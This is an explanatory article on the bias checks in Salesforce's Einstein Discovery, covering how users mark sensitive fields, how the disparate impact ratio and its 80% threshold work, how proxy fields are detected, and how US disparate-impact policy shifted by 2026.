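# Bias detection and sensitive-field flagging in Salesforce Einstein

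## What the features do, who made them and how Salesforce described them

Einstein Discovery, made by the American software company Salesforce, lets business users train predictive models on their own customer records without writing code. It includes checks for bias. A user can mark a field, such as age or postal code, as sensitive, and the tool then reports unequal outcomes between groups and flags other fields that could stand in for it. Salesforce presents these checks as an example of its work on AI ethics.

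The example of a bank that makes car loans shows what the checks are for. Suppose the bank keeps a table of past borrowers, with a row for each person and a column, or field, for each detail, such as age, income, postal code and whether the person repaid. A predictive model is a formula that software fits to these rows, which the bank can then use to estimate a new applicant's chance of repaying. Kathy Baxter, who began Salesforce's Ethical AI practice, used the car-loan example in Salesforce's *Dirty Data or Biased Data?* (2018), a post for people who run AI systems without a background in statistics. She pointed out that no model predicts perfectly and that the errors harm different people. An applicant who would have repaid suffers if the model turns them down, and the bank suffers if the model approves someone who defaults, so somebody at the bank has to decide how much of each error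 to accept.

The law narrows that choice. *Use Einstein Discovery to Detect and Prevent Bias in Models*, a unit of Salesforce's online training, defines a protected class as a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law restricts decisions. It lists lending among the industries where discrimination on these grounds is illegal. Deleting the race column may not be enough to keep the bank's model from discriminating. Redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, segregated American housing in the 1930s and still affects who lives in which postal code. A model that uses postal codes can therefore sort applicants partly by race, even without a race column. A field that can stand in for a sensitive one in this way is called a proxy field. Baxter said that zip code plus income equals race, which overstates the link.

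### The products and their names

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep track of their dealings with customers. Einstein is its brand name for the AI in that software. Two Einstein tools let customers train their own models, and Salesforce (2019) listed both as generally available in a press release of 17 April 2019. In Einstein Prediction Builder, an administrator chooses a field and, with a few clicks, creates a model that predicts it and shows the prediction in the customer's record. Einstein Discovery searches historical data for patterns, predicts an outcome, lists the factors behind the prediction and suggests what might improve the outcome. Its predictions can also be used in other companies' software. In 2019 Salesforce gave the example of feeding a personnel system a score for which employees are likely to resign, so it clearly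 meant the tool to be used in decisions about people as well as invoices and sales leads.

The suite that includes Einstein Discovery has changed its name more than once, which makes older documentation confusing. In 2019 and 2020 it was Einstein Analytics. By the summer of 2021 it was Tableau CRM, as the consultancy Atrium noted in *Tableau CRM Summer '21 New Features* (2021). It is now CRM Analytics. Einstein Discovery has kept its name throughout, and Salesforce's help page *CRM Analytics*, which carries a banner about security requirements for summer 2026, still lists it as part of the suite.

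The bias checks described here belong to Einstein Discovery. For the simpler tool, Salesforce gave administrators advice in *Einstein Prediction Builder*, a post on thinking through predictions "with bias in mind". The company explained that a model trained on old records will repeat their patterns, including those the administrator doesn't want, and that records covering only a fraction of the cases will probably give inaccurate and unfair predictions.

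### The Ethical AI practice

Baxter was a user researcher at Salesforce when she began helping the Einstein product teams identify ethical risks. She had previously worked in user research at Google, eBay and Oracle, and her degrees are in psychology, according to her Salesforce biography, *Kathy Baxter*. In 2018 she wrote a job description for a dedicated role and soon held it, according to *How Salesforce Infuses Ethics into its AI*, a newsroom article that Salesforce (2020) published on 5 August. By the end of her first year she had laid the groundwork for the company's Trusted AI Principles, which commit it to AI that is responsible, accountable, transparent, empowering and inclusive.

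The newsroom article is more informative about the working methods than these principles are, and one early finding in it clearly reflects a user researcher's influence. Customers did not trust a prediction unless they knew the criteria behind it, but they differed in how much they wanted to know. Salesforce expected users of Einstein Discovery to want every factor in the model, with its strength and direction, while a sales representative without statistical training might find the same display overwhelming.

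Salesforce then placed this work under a new, larger Office of Ethical and Humane Use. In December 2018, Salesforce (2018) announced that Paula Goldman would lead the office as the company's first Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer, starting on 7 January 2019. She came from Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder, where she had led a unit on technology and society, and had already served on the new office's advisory council. Her job at Salesforce included "ethics by design", the company's phrase for bringing ethical principles into how it designs, builds and sells all its software.

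Two procedures show what the phrase means in practice. In consequence scanning, a product team tries to anticipate the unintended effects of a new feature and work out how to limit the harm. Salesforce reported in 2020 that all its product teams had adopted the exercise. Baxter also helped set up a similar process called release readiness planning, according to the chipmaker NVIDIA, which interviewed her for its podcast. The other procedure is review by a Data Science Review Board, managed by leaders from research and data science, which follows models from prototype to product and asks whether the team has removed bias from the training data. The board reviews models built inside Salesforce, so it would presumably never see a loan model that a bank trains for itself. Any protection Salesforce offers for those models has to be part of the product the bank is using.

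The sources support only a modest claim about how much of that protection is the ethics team's own work. They show the team advising others. Baxter worked through the risks of Einstein products with the teams building them, and her biography says she develops good practice and teaches it to employees, customers and the industry. The sources also show one case in which the ethics team helped to change a product. Its members worked with the Marketing Cloud Einstein group to target people by interests and behaviour instead of demographics. They reasoned that advertising make-up only to women misses men and non-binary people who buy it.

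There is less evidence about who made the bias checks in Einstein Discovery. In the same newsroom article, Salesforce credits the feature to the company as a whole. When the trade publication CRN covered the launch in 2019, in *Salesforce's Latest Einstein Upgrades Empower Developers To Deliver Custom AI*, Marco Casalaina, vice president of product for Einstein, presented the feature. The closest to a direct link between Baxter and the checks is NVIDIA's statement that she supports including safeguards in Salesforce technology. It is reasonable to think that she and her colleagues argued for the checks and perhaps had a say in their design, but the sources do not show that they specified or built them.

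The gap may have an innocent explanation. Yoav Schlesinger, a principal in the practice, told Salesforce's newsroom that he wanted a "moral muscle memory" across the company, with responsibility for ethics moving from a central hub to the teams that build the products. If that happened, product teams would routinely design bias checks with little visible involvement from the ethics team. Its involvement would also be hard to see if the team had little influence, and public statements alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

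### From "protected" to "sensitive" fields

The earliest description is Baxter's post from October 2018. It included a screenshot that, she wrote, showed Einstein Analytics flagging the combination of zip code and income as a potential proxy for race. She did not say whether anyone had first set the software to look for this.

Six months later, in a press release of April 2019, Salesforce gave the feature its first name, "Protected Fields". It was then in pilot, available only to selected customers. In the company's example, an administrator who wants to avoid racial bias includes the zip code without realising that it correlates with race, and a pop-up alert appears automatically.

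Casalaina gave CRN a different account, in which customers would first designate certain fields as protected. They could then keep those fields out of the calculation and eliminate any results that correlated with them. He also promised more, since removing everything that correlates with race goes much further than warning about a postal code.

The feature customers received was closer to Casalaina's order of events than to the press release, and it did less than either had suggested. In the release notes for Summer '19, Salesforce (2019) instructed users to select a field and click "Protect this variable". The software then left that field out of the model and notified the user if the field had a correlation of 50% or more with the outcome. The example in the notes doesn't match this rule, because it describes a correlation between ZIP code and household income, two fields that might both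 go into the model. Read literally, the rule means the bank would learn that race correlates with repayment, but not that postal code stands in for race, which is the danger the press release had described. The feature was probably generally available by then, since other features in the same notes are labeled "Pilot" and this one is not.

A year later, Salesforce changed both the name and the behaviour. For Summer '20, Salesforce (2020) told users to tick a box reading "This variable contains sensitive data", after which the software would highlight the field in its findings and let users filter by it. The release notes give few details, but Laurie Rugemer, a data scientist at the consultancy Atrium, wrote in *Einstein Discovery* (2020) that the new checkbox looks at disparate impact, meaning unequal outcomes between groups, and at proxies for the sensitive field. Today's feature is recognisably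 the same, but the box now reads "Analyze for bias" and the training unit adds a threshold of 80% for judging the outcomes.

Salesforce itself used the term "protected fields" in 2019 and moved to "sensitive" in 2020. The newer term is more accurate, since users can mark any field, including postal code, which is not a protected class. More importantly, the effect of marking a field also changed. In 2019, it removed the field from the model. In an August 2020 newsroom article, Salesforce explained that an administrator marks the sensitive fields, the software flags other fields that correlate highly with them, and the administrator then decides whether to exclude any of them. Marking a field no longer removed it automatically. This is arguably an improvement, because deleting the race column hides a disparity without fixing it, but an administrator can now mark a field, ignore the report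 and keep everything in the model.

### Flags, alerts and a warning on postal codes

The 2020 newsroom article is the clearest public description of the feature, and it puts the user's step first. Later, looser descriptions tend to omit that step. On its undated page for the interview with Baxter, NVIDIA writes that Einstein Discovery alerts users when they might be using sensitive variables such as age, race or gender, which a reader would naturally take to mean an automatic warning. This wording is a podcast producer's summary and is weak evidence of how the product works.

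In April 2022, Salesforce's *Trust in the Time of AI* (2022) listed "bias flags" among the guardrails in its products and explained that they alert users when a field like ZIP code may create unwanted bias. The post doesn't mention which product has the flags or whether users have to turn them on. If they are the checks in Einstein Discovery, the description omits that the user must select "Analyze for bias" and then train the model before any finding appears, as the training unit shows. A bank employee who had read only the 2022 post could reasonably take the absence of alerts to mean that the software had found no bias, when nobody had requested the analysis.

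By 2024 Salesforce had a warning that, by Goldman's description, appears without the user asking for it. She described it that April at a conference in London organised by Fortune, which published the recording. In Model Builder, a separate product in which customers build predictive models or connect their own generative ones, a user who brings postal code into a model gets what she called "a little warning toggle". She did not explain what triggers it. Recognising a column of postal codes would be enough, which is much easier than measuring whether the postal codes in a particular bank's records correlate with race. Rogelberg (2024) placed the warning on generative models in Fortune's report of the talk, *The next AI winter could be caused by users’ trust issues*. Goldman's words fit predictive models better, because those take a field such as postal code as an input.

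Her other example came from a Salesforce marketing product that builds audiences, or segments, for email campaigns. When the AI proposes a segment that includes demographics, the boxes for those demographics start out unchecked, and the marketer has to tick them to include them. Goldman's reason, which echoes the make-up case of 2020, was that people who recently bought dresses may be a better audience than women of a certain age. This is the only safeguard Salesforce described that gives the cautious result when the user does nothing. The Model Builder warning at least shows such a user a message, while Einstein Discovery runs no bias analysis unless the user acts.

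### Making the right choice easy and the wrong one hard

Baxter gave the principle behind these features in 2020. She wanted product teams to ask how to make it as easy as possible for customers to do the right thing, and "as hard – or even impossible – for them to do the wrong thing". The reasoning is that people configuring software are in a hurry and mostly accept the defaults, so whoever chooses the defaults influences the outcome, intentionally or not. A well-placed extra click makes people stop and think, which Goldman called "mindful friction". Salesforce had conceded in 2022 that its guardrails slow users down, because they need time to find out why a field was flagged and decide what to do about it. The company argued that in return customers get AI that they and their own customers can trust.

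By that standard, the unchecked boxes in marketing do well. Einstein Discovery does rather badly because it makes being careful more work. A careful administrator has to find the right field, mark it, train the model and read a report, but can get a working model with less effort without the checks. Nothing in the published descriptions makes the wrong choice impossible.

Critics can also object that any warning, prompted or not, leaves both the decision and the responsibility with the customer. If the bank's model discriminates, Salesforce can point to the flag the bank ignored or the box it never ticked. The loan applicants bear the consequences but don't see the flag or the box.

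Salesforce's reply is that it does not know enough to make the decision. Baxter wrote in 2018 that customers know the context of their business and their data, so the customer "must be the ultimate decision maker". She gave the example of a drug company. Using gender to market an asthma drug may be a mistake, since both sexes have asthma, but ignoring it when marketing a prostate cancer drug would be absurd. In the newsroom article's example, a college with a mandate to admit students from its own state has good reason to use ZIP codes, while a bank that uses them to decide on loans may end up discriminating by race. Software that blocked ZIP codes would be wrong for the college. Goldman likewise said in 2024 that using demographics is sometimes fine and sometimes introduces bias, and that telling which is a matter of judgement. Baxter added that people disagree about what is fair, which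 is another reason for a supplier to hesitate before settling the question for thousands of customers.

This is a good argument against banning fields outright, but a weaker defence of relying on customers' judgement. Salesforce sold these tools in 2019 on the promise that AI was no longer reserved for data scientists, and said it had built them because data scientists were scarce. An administrator who has to weigh a proxy field against a business need may therefore never have heard of proxy fields. Salesforce responds to this with education, offering training units and model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's purpose, data and limits. Einstein Discovery supplies a template for the card and automatically adds the findings on unequal outcomes, but a person still has to create the card and fill in the rest.

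The argument from context does even less to explain why Einstein Discovery runs the analysis only when a user ticks a box. The software could check every field that looks like age, sex, race or postal code and show the result, and the bank would still be free to keep or drop the field. Goldman's description of Model Builder suggests that Salesforce came to see this, at least for postal codes. Schlesinger had said in 2020 that selling to businesses gives Salesforce a greater responsibility because each customer reaches so many other people, and that reasoning favours running the check automatically.

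## Marking a field as sensitive and measuring disparate impact

Einstein Discovery has a quick and a slow way to set up a model, and only the slow one includes the bias analysis. Gonçalves (2024), in *Leveraging CRM Insights*, a master's dissertation at the University of Porto, went through the steps with 32,560 American census records. After uploading the records, the user picks the field to predict and whether to maximise or minimise it. Gonçalves chose to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and selected "maximise" only because she could not skip the question. The bank in the car-loan example would predict default and minimise it.

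The user then chooses how to select the remaining fields. Under "Automated", the software picks the fields it rates most relevant, and the user skips the bias settings. Under "Manual", the user ticks "Analyze for bias" on each field that needs checking, then trains the model. A user who chose "Automated" has to train a new version using "Manual" to get the bias analysis.

After training, the user sees a disparate impact alert if a marked field fails the test, along with a graph of the field's groups. The same run also reports on proxy fields. Salesforce's help page, as Gonçalves quotes it, describes the alert as a sign of "a significant discrepancy in how different classes are being treated". In her first model, the alert concerned age. Among people aged 45 to 50, 39.91% were in the higher income group, compared with 0.46% of those aged 17 to 22. Salesforce tells users in its training unit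 that disparate impact "means that the data reflects discriminatory practices". That claim is too strong, since young people earn less than middle-aged people for many reasons besides discrimination.

Gonçalves could ignore the alert or exclude the field. Excluding a field means retraining the model without it, and when she excluded age, the new version produced no alert. The disparity may have remained without triggering one. The software probably had no age groups left to compare once age was removed from the training data, and weekly working hours, which varied with age in her records, stayed in the model.

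### The ratio and the outcome it counts

The test behind the alert is a single division. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get a given outcome, and the disparate impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of a reference group:

Disparate impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the reference group

Salesforce illustrates this with unpaid invoices and postal codes. The postal code with the highest rate of late payment is the reference and scores 100%. If 75% of customers in postal code A pay late and 45% in postal code B do, B scores 45/75, or 60%. The software highlights every group below 80%, so it highlights B.

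This is a strange result, because B is where customers pay on time more often. The user in the example has even told the software to minimise late payment, and the reference is still the group with the most of it. It seems that the calculation ignores which outcome the business, or the customer, would prefer. Counting on-time payment instead reverses the finding, although nothing about the customers has changed:

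| Outcome counted | Rate in A | Rate in B | Reference group | Group below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 75% | 45% | A | B, at 45/75 = 60% |
| On-time payment | 25% | 55% | B | A, at 25/55 = about 45% |

In this example the user gets an alert either way, and only the highlighted group differs. With rarer outcomes, which outcome the bank counts can determine whether it gets an alert. Suppose 10% of the bank's borrowers in A default and 5% in B. If the bank counts defaults, the ratio is 5/10, or 50%, well below the threshold. If it counts repayments, the ratio is 90/95, or about 95%, and the bank sees no alert. Because most borrowers repay, a lender that counts repayments will rarely see a low ratio in its past records, even where one group defaults twice as often as another.

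Who is harmed depends on what the business does with the prediction, so neither version shows it. If the business demands advance payment from customers who seem likely to pay late, customers in A are harmed. If it offers the likely late payers a payment plan instead, customers in A benefit, and customers in B who would have liked a plan miss out.

DataRobot, a competing platform for building predictive models, deals with part of this problem by having the user also name a "favorable outcome", which its *Bias and Fairness reference* defines as the one the affected person would prefer. In the reference's lending example, the model predicts default, but the favourable outcome is "will not default", and the software compares groups on that. The user still has to choose the right outcome, but a low score then points to the group that is doing badly.

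It is also unclear whether Einstein Discovery calculates disparate impact from recorded outcomes or from the model's predictions. Salesforce refers to disparate impact "in your data" and uses customers' payment records as its example, which suggests recorded outcomes. The percentages Gonçalves saw among the software's findings are consistent with this. Their average, 24.08%, is exactly the share of people in her records who earned more than $50,000 (7,841 of 32,560), whereas her first model predicted such an income for only 2,396 people, or about 7%. But some of her alerts vanished when she changed only the algorithm, which could not happen if the alerts depended on the records alone. The alert therefore probably uses the model's predictions, even though the findings displayed near it describe recorded outcomes. The difference matters to the bank because how its past borrowers fared may not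 match how its model would treat the next applicant.

### Where the 80% comes from

The threshold comes from employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, and other agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies generally regard a selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group that is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the guidelines, selection means being hired or promoted, which is a favorable outcome, but Salesforce applied the same calculation to late payment, which is an unfavorable one.

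Salesforce writes in the training unit that regulated industries, such as employment, lending and healthcare, "require" a ratio of at least 80%. The guidelines do not support this. They cover only employment decisions, not lending or healthcare, and even for employers the 80% ratio is not a requirement. A smaller difference, such as a ratio of 85%, can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one, such as a ratio of 70%, may not count if it is based on small numbers, so the ratio alone does not show whether an employer is complying with the law.

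Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, wrote that the four-fifths rule is "not a legal rule for establishing discrimination" and that it often flags practices that don't deserve scrutiny and misses some that do. Salesforce is one of many to overlook this. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticised popular fairness software for turning the rule into code and leaving out the legal detail around it. DataRobot's reference page describes a hiring ratio below 80% as a violation of the law. By contrast, *Common fairness metrics*, in the guide to the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, presents the four-fifths rule as a very common misuse.

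Chiraag Bains, a civil rights lawyer who served in the Biden White House, describes the three-step legal test for disparate impact in a January 2026 report for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The person suing must first show that a particular practice of the employer causes a statistically significant disparity, usually one with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that the job requires it. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the employer equally well.

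Einstein Discovery's ratio is relevant only to the first step, and is a weak measure even there. In employment cases, the comparison must be limited to people who were qualified and available for the job, but the software compares everyone in the table. Postal code is also not a protected class, so B's 60% is at most a reason to check the demographics of the people who live there.

### Federal agencies since 2025

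Salesforce's use of the word "require" has become harder to defend since the Trump administration turned against disparate-impact liability, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to eliminate its use "to the maximum degree possible". That December, according to Bains, the Justice Department repealed its rules against discriminatory effects in federally funded programmes without taking public comment.

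The department then challenged the source of the four-fifths rule. On 9 June 2026 its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines, identified by the law firm Seyfarth as the Uniform Guidelines, are unconstitutional. As Knappenberger reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026), the office objected that the guidelines create liability from effects alone and so push employers towards decisions based on race. In its view, an employer should only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, which is far easier to prove than necessity.

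Other agencies also pulled back from disparate impact that summer. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule for schools in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in August, according to Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026). It gave up such cases on the ground that alleging discrimination without intent exceeds its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

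The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines themselves. By October 2026 the proposed rescission was with the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027. Under that agenda, other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

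Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991, and an agency cannot undo that by changing its guidance. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argued that the Act still protects workers whom AI hiring tools reject unfairly. She chaired the EEOC and, like Bains, opposes the administration's policy, but the text of the law supports her on this point. Bains also lists the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which would cover the bank's car loans, as imposing disparate impact liability, though the explicit 1991 wording applies only to employment. A company with a ratio of 60% is less likely to hear from a federal agency than it was in 2024, but rejected applicants can still sue.

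### Small groups and unequal errors

Even if the law were settled, one problem with the ratio is that it can fall below 80% by chance. Suppose every customer, wherever they live, has a 50% chance of paying late. In a postal code with ten customers, there is about a 17% chance that three or fewer will pay late, which would put the postal code below 80% of a reference rate of 50%. With twenty postal codes of that size, there is about a 98% chance that at least one will fall below that threshold.

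Using the highest rate as the reference makes this worse, because extreme rates tend to occur in tiny groups. A postal code whose only customer paid late has a rate of 100%. It would become the reference, and every postal code with a rate under 80% would fail. Salesforce may guard against this in the software, but the training unit mentions neither a minimum group size nor a significance test.

Other products document such a test. DataRobot calculates a Z score to decide whether a group has enough data for a trustworthy result. In its example, a dataset has 10,000 rows for men and 100 for women, and the software labels the data for women as insufficient. SolasAI, a library for fairness testing, treats a ratio as meaningful only if it is below 0.80 and statistically significant. SolasAI's rule is closer to the guidelines and would spare an administrator many false alarms.

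A significance test would also help with very large groups, where the fixed threshold can miss real disparities. If a bank approves 60% of 100,000 applicants from one group and 51% of 100,000 from another, the ratio is 85% and the bank gets no alert. Chance cannot explain a nine-point gap between groups this large, and 9,000 more people in the second group would have received loans at the first group's approval rate.

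Equal selection rates can also hide unequal errors. Suppose two groups each have 100 loan applicants, 50 of whom would repay. The bank approves 50 applicants from each group, so the ratio is 100%. In the first group, it approves the 50 who would repay. In the second, it approves 25 who would repay and 25 who would default. Half of the creditworthy applicants in the second group are wrongly rejected, compared with none in the first.

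Salesforce is aware of the distinction. Another of its training units, *Recognize Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a cautious bank will lean towards refusing people who would have repaid. Einstein Discovery reports error rates for the model as a whole, but the bias analysis in the training material doesn't break them down by group. DataRobot has separate measures for this. One, "true favorable rate parity", compares how often the model predicted the good outcome for the people in each group who actually had it. In the loan example, the rates would be 100% and 50%.

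Adding such a measure would not settle what is fair, since a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. DataRobot recommends comparing selection rates when the organisation controls the outcome or is willing to depart from past patterns, and comparing errors when it wants the model to be equally accurate for each group. A bank probably needs both, because if it looked only at the ratio, it could improve its score by approving more people from the second group almost at random.

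### The model card

Users can document their decision about an alert in a model card. To create one, the user opens a prediction from the Model Manager screen and clicks "+ Model Card". Salesforce fills in the template's statistics, including ratings of the model's quality, the distribution of outcomes in the training data and each field's correlation with the outcome. It also places the disparate impact graph in the "Ethical Considerations" section, with space for comments. The user can record which fields they dropped and why.

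Including the graph automatically is a good decision, because a user who ignored an alert would otherwise have a reason to leave it out. The explanations can still be missing without readers noticing, because only completed fields appear on the finished card. If nobody explains why the bank kept postal code in the model, the card shows no blank field. The most important field may be "Primary Intended Use Cases". A colleague who sees postal code B at 60% cannot tell whether that helps or harms the people in B without knowing what the model counts and how the company treats customers who score high.

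## Finding proxy fields

Deleting the race column from the bank's loan records leaves its proxies in place and can even give them more weight. Suppose one racial group repaid less often in the past, perhaps because the bank charged its members higher interest, and most of the group live in a few postal codes. A model trained with the race column can use race to account for the difference in repayment, but a model trained without it will use postal code to account for as much of the difference as possible.

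Even without a column for sex, a model can often infer it from the remaining fields. Arthur, a company that sells bias-detection software, gives an example in its post *Mining for Proxies in Machine Learning Systems*. It took a public census dataset of about 30,000 adults, probably the one Gonçalves used, and looked for values of marital status, occupation and education that identify a person's sex. Among married people in repair jobs, 99% were men, and this combination covered 8% of the dataset. Most of the other strong patterns covered only 1% to 5% each, but there were many of them.

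A field can be a good proxy for a sensitive field and still have little effect on a model's predictions. If marital status has nothing to do with repayment, a loan model will give it little weight, even if marital status predicts sex well. The user therefore needs to know both which fields are proxies and how much each one affects the predictions.

### The "90% proxy"

Einstein Discovery shows proxies as a bar graph of the fields that correlate with the marked field. In the training unit's invoice example, the marked field is postal code, and the graph shows that Account Name, the customer's name, is a "90% proxy" for it. Salesforce infers that many of the postal codes with the most late payment ranked so high because of a single account. This doesn't follow from the 90%, which measures how closely names match postal codes, not who paid late. One customer who pays late is a different problem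 from a neighbourhood that does, and to tell which it is, the user would have to look at late payment account by account.

Salesforce does not explain in the training unit how it calculates the percentage. It could be a correlation, or the share of postal codes that the software would predict correctly from the name, and these can give different numbers for the same records. The unit gives a threshold of 80% for disparate impact but none for proxies, so the user has to decide whether 90%, or 40%, is a reason to drop a field. In an interview with Maguire (2020) in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, Baxter acknowledged that people working on AI ethics had not yet agreed on a safe level of bias.

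Account Name is also an odd example, because a field can score high simply by having many distinct values. If every account has one office, the name determines the postal code exactly, and so would the phone number. Invoice numbers are a more extreme case, since each occurs only once. Within the table they "predict" every other field perfectly, but a model can learn nothing from them about the next invoice. Account names are more useful, because customers come back and a model could learn that a particular one pays late. But the 90% is not evidence that the names carry any information about race.

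The software can at least recognise fields with many distinct values. Salesforce's *Einstein Discovery REST API Developer Guide* (2025) lists a setting that marks them as "high cardinality", next to the one that marks fields as sensitive. It is unclear whether the proxy score takes this into account, but the Account Name example suggests that it doesn't.

### The patent

Salesforce's *Recognition of biases in data and models*, US patent 10,984,283, describes in much more detail how a check of this kind could work. Its inventors are Sarah Aerni, Natalie Casey, Shubha Nabar, Melissa Runfeldt and Sara Beth Asher. Salesforce filed the application on 10 September 2019, about five months after it announced Protected Fields, and received the patent on 20 April 2021. The printed abstract describes a different invention, so the description and claims are the parts to rely on.

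The patent describes a design and does not show what the product runs. In that design, the user first chooses the field to predict and the fields to train on. The software then searches the chosen fields for signs of bias against a protected class. It automatically flags some that Salesforce identified in advance: first name (which suggests gender), last name (ethnicity), birthdate (age) and ZIP code (demographics in general). The user can name other fields they consider biased, and the software looks for similar ones. The user can also supply a formula for finding biased fields. The software checks the remaining fields with statistical tests. It then lists the suspect fields with a bias score for each, and trains the model after the user selects which ones to exclude.

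This order is better than the one in Einstein Discovery, where users see the findings after training, when they already have a working model they may be reluctant to change. The automatic flags would also allow the ZIP code alert that Salesforce promised in April 2019. Without a race column, software can give that alert only if someone has given it information about ZIP codes beforehand.

*Recognition Of Biases In Data And Models* (Aerni, Asher and colleagues, application as published in March 2021) uses gender to illustrate the tests. The software guesses from each person's first name whether they are male or "not male". For a numerical field such as income, it calculates the correlation with that guess or runs a t-test, which compares the average incomes of the two groups. For a field of categories, it calculates a statistic called Cramér's V. It does the same for free text after sorting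 it into a limited number of buckets.

The preset flags and the user's formula were optional in the application's claims, but every independent claim of the granted patent includes both. The training unit for Einstein Discovery mentions no way to enter such a formula, which is another reason not to assume the patent describes that product.

### Cramér's V

Cramér's V measures how strongly two fields are associated, from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one. It is based on chi-squared (χ²), which compares the number of people in each cell of a table with the number expected if the fields were unrelated:

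χ² = sum over all cells of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

V = √(χ² ÷ (n × (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of people and k is the number of categories in whichever field has fewer. Take a hypothetical case of two postal areas with 100 people each:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Area A | 80 | 20 |
| Area B | 20 | 80 |

If area and group were unrelated, each cell would contain 50 people. Each cell differs from that by 30, so it contributes 30² ÷ 50 = 18, and χ² = 4 × 18 = 72. With n = 200 and k = 2, V = √(72 ÷ 200) = 0.6.

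Using the same table to guess each person's group from their area would give the right answer 80% of the time. A supplier could justify calling the area a 60% proxy or an 80% proxy, so "90%" means little without the formula. The share of correct guesses also needs a baseline. If 90% of a company's customers are in one postal code, guessing that code for every customer will be right 90% of the time without using any other field.

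V tends to rise with the number of categories, even when the two fields are unrelated. If those 200 people each drew one of 51 labels at random, V between label and group would typically be about 0.5, nearly as high as for the postal areas. The patent's tests reduce this problem by limiting the number of categories.

Cramér's V can also be low for a field with one very revealing value. Arthur gives the example of a column recording whether a person is pregnant, where "yes" reveals the person's sex but "no" reveals almost nothing about it. With 500 men and 500 women, 20 of them pregnant, V is only about 0.14, although a model can identify those 20 women with certainty.

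### Fields that are proxies only together

A more serious weakness is that a test of one field at a time can miss a combination. Suppose a company has 200 customers and two yes/no fields, one for whether the customer gets paper bills and one for whether they pay by card:

| Paper bills | Pays by card | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 50 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 50 |
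| No | No | 50 | 0 |

Of the 100 customers who get paper bills, 50 are in each group, and the same is true of the 100 who don't. Customers who pay by card are also split evenly between the groups, as are those who don't. V is therefore 0 for each field, and a field-by-field test would flag neither. But the two fields together determine the group exactly, because customers with matching answers are in Group 1 and the others are in Group 2. If the software treated the pair as one field with four values, V would be 1.

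Real data is rarely as neat as the table, but Arthur's example of married repair workers shows that combinations of fields do matter. A simple linear model adds up the separate effect of each field, so it could not use the pattern in the table. Models built from decision trees can, so the risk grew when Einstein Discovery added them. Atrium reported that this happened in Summer '20, the same release that introduced the proxy check.

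It is unclear whether the check looks at combinations of fields. The 2018 screenshot that Baxter described showed a combination, zip code with income, but the graph in the training unit appears to show one field at a time. The patent calls its Cramér's V tests "multi-variate", but those it describes compare one field with one guess about gender. A user's formula might catch a combination if the user already suspected it.

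Arthur's own method searches directly for combinations of values. It counts how often values occur together and keeps the combinations that predict the sensitive value with high confidence. This takes more computation, because 50 fields make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. With so many candidates, some will look like proxies by chance, so a company would have to confirm the findings on records it had held back from the search.

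### Fairness through awareness

Most of these tests require data on which group each person belongs to. This is why Baxter argues for "fairness through awareness", which means collecting sensitive data "to see correlations in the data but not make decisions" on that data or its proxies. A bank that records its borrowers' race can discover that postal code correlates with race and compare how the model treats each group. Without that data, the bank may be discriminating just as much but has no direct way to tell.

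Maguire objected that a company that has collected the data might use it to make decisions. The worry is reasonable, and Einstein Discovery does little to address it, because a field marked as sensitive stays in the model unless the administrator removes it.

In a post on three types of fields to exclude from Einstein predictions, Salesforce told administrators to leave out sensitive data, including racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, trade-union membership and health. Its main reasons were customers' trust and privacy law, not discrimination. The list reflects this by omitting sex, age and postal code, although an administrator could include them under "any other data" too sensitive to use.

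The two pieces of advice are compatible if the company keeps sensitive data in its database and out of the model. Salesforce's 2020 guidance on bias for Prediction Builder users illustrates this with an imaginary game shop. Its administrator, Claire, wants to predict which customers will be interested in a board game, so that the shop can email them an offer. She and her business partner, Yoseph, don't want gender to influence the choice. She removes the gender field from the model, along with "nameChanged", because Yoseph knows that most customers who change their names are women who have married. She keeps gender in the shop's records. Before training, she runs a report on the gender of the customers whose preferences the model will learn from, and afterwards she runs a similar one on the model's predictions. When she sees that the model is using zip code, she removes that too, because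 of its link with race.

Claire's method is sound, though it relies heavily on people noticing things. For example, Yoseph spots the name field, but no software measures it. Claire then accepts a field that strongly affects the predictions, which records whether a customer has a family member on the account. Her reason, that families buy board games, makes sense, but Arthur found marital status to be among the better proxies for sex, and she could have compared the field with gender in a few minutes. She also has no report on race, so she cannot tell whether removing zip code made any difference.

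Both pieces of advice are harder to follow together in Einstein Discovery, because the user marks a field for analysis while choosing what goes into the model. When Gonçalves excluded age, her alert about age also disappeared. An administrator could train a first model with race included and marked for analysis, note the proxies, and then train a second model without race or the worst proxies. They would never use the first model for decisions. To check the second, they would compare its predictions by race in a separate report, as Claire did with gender.

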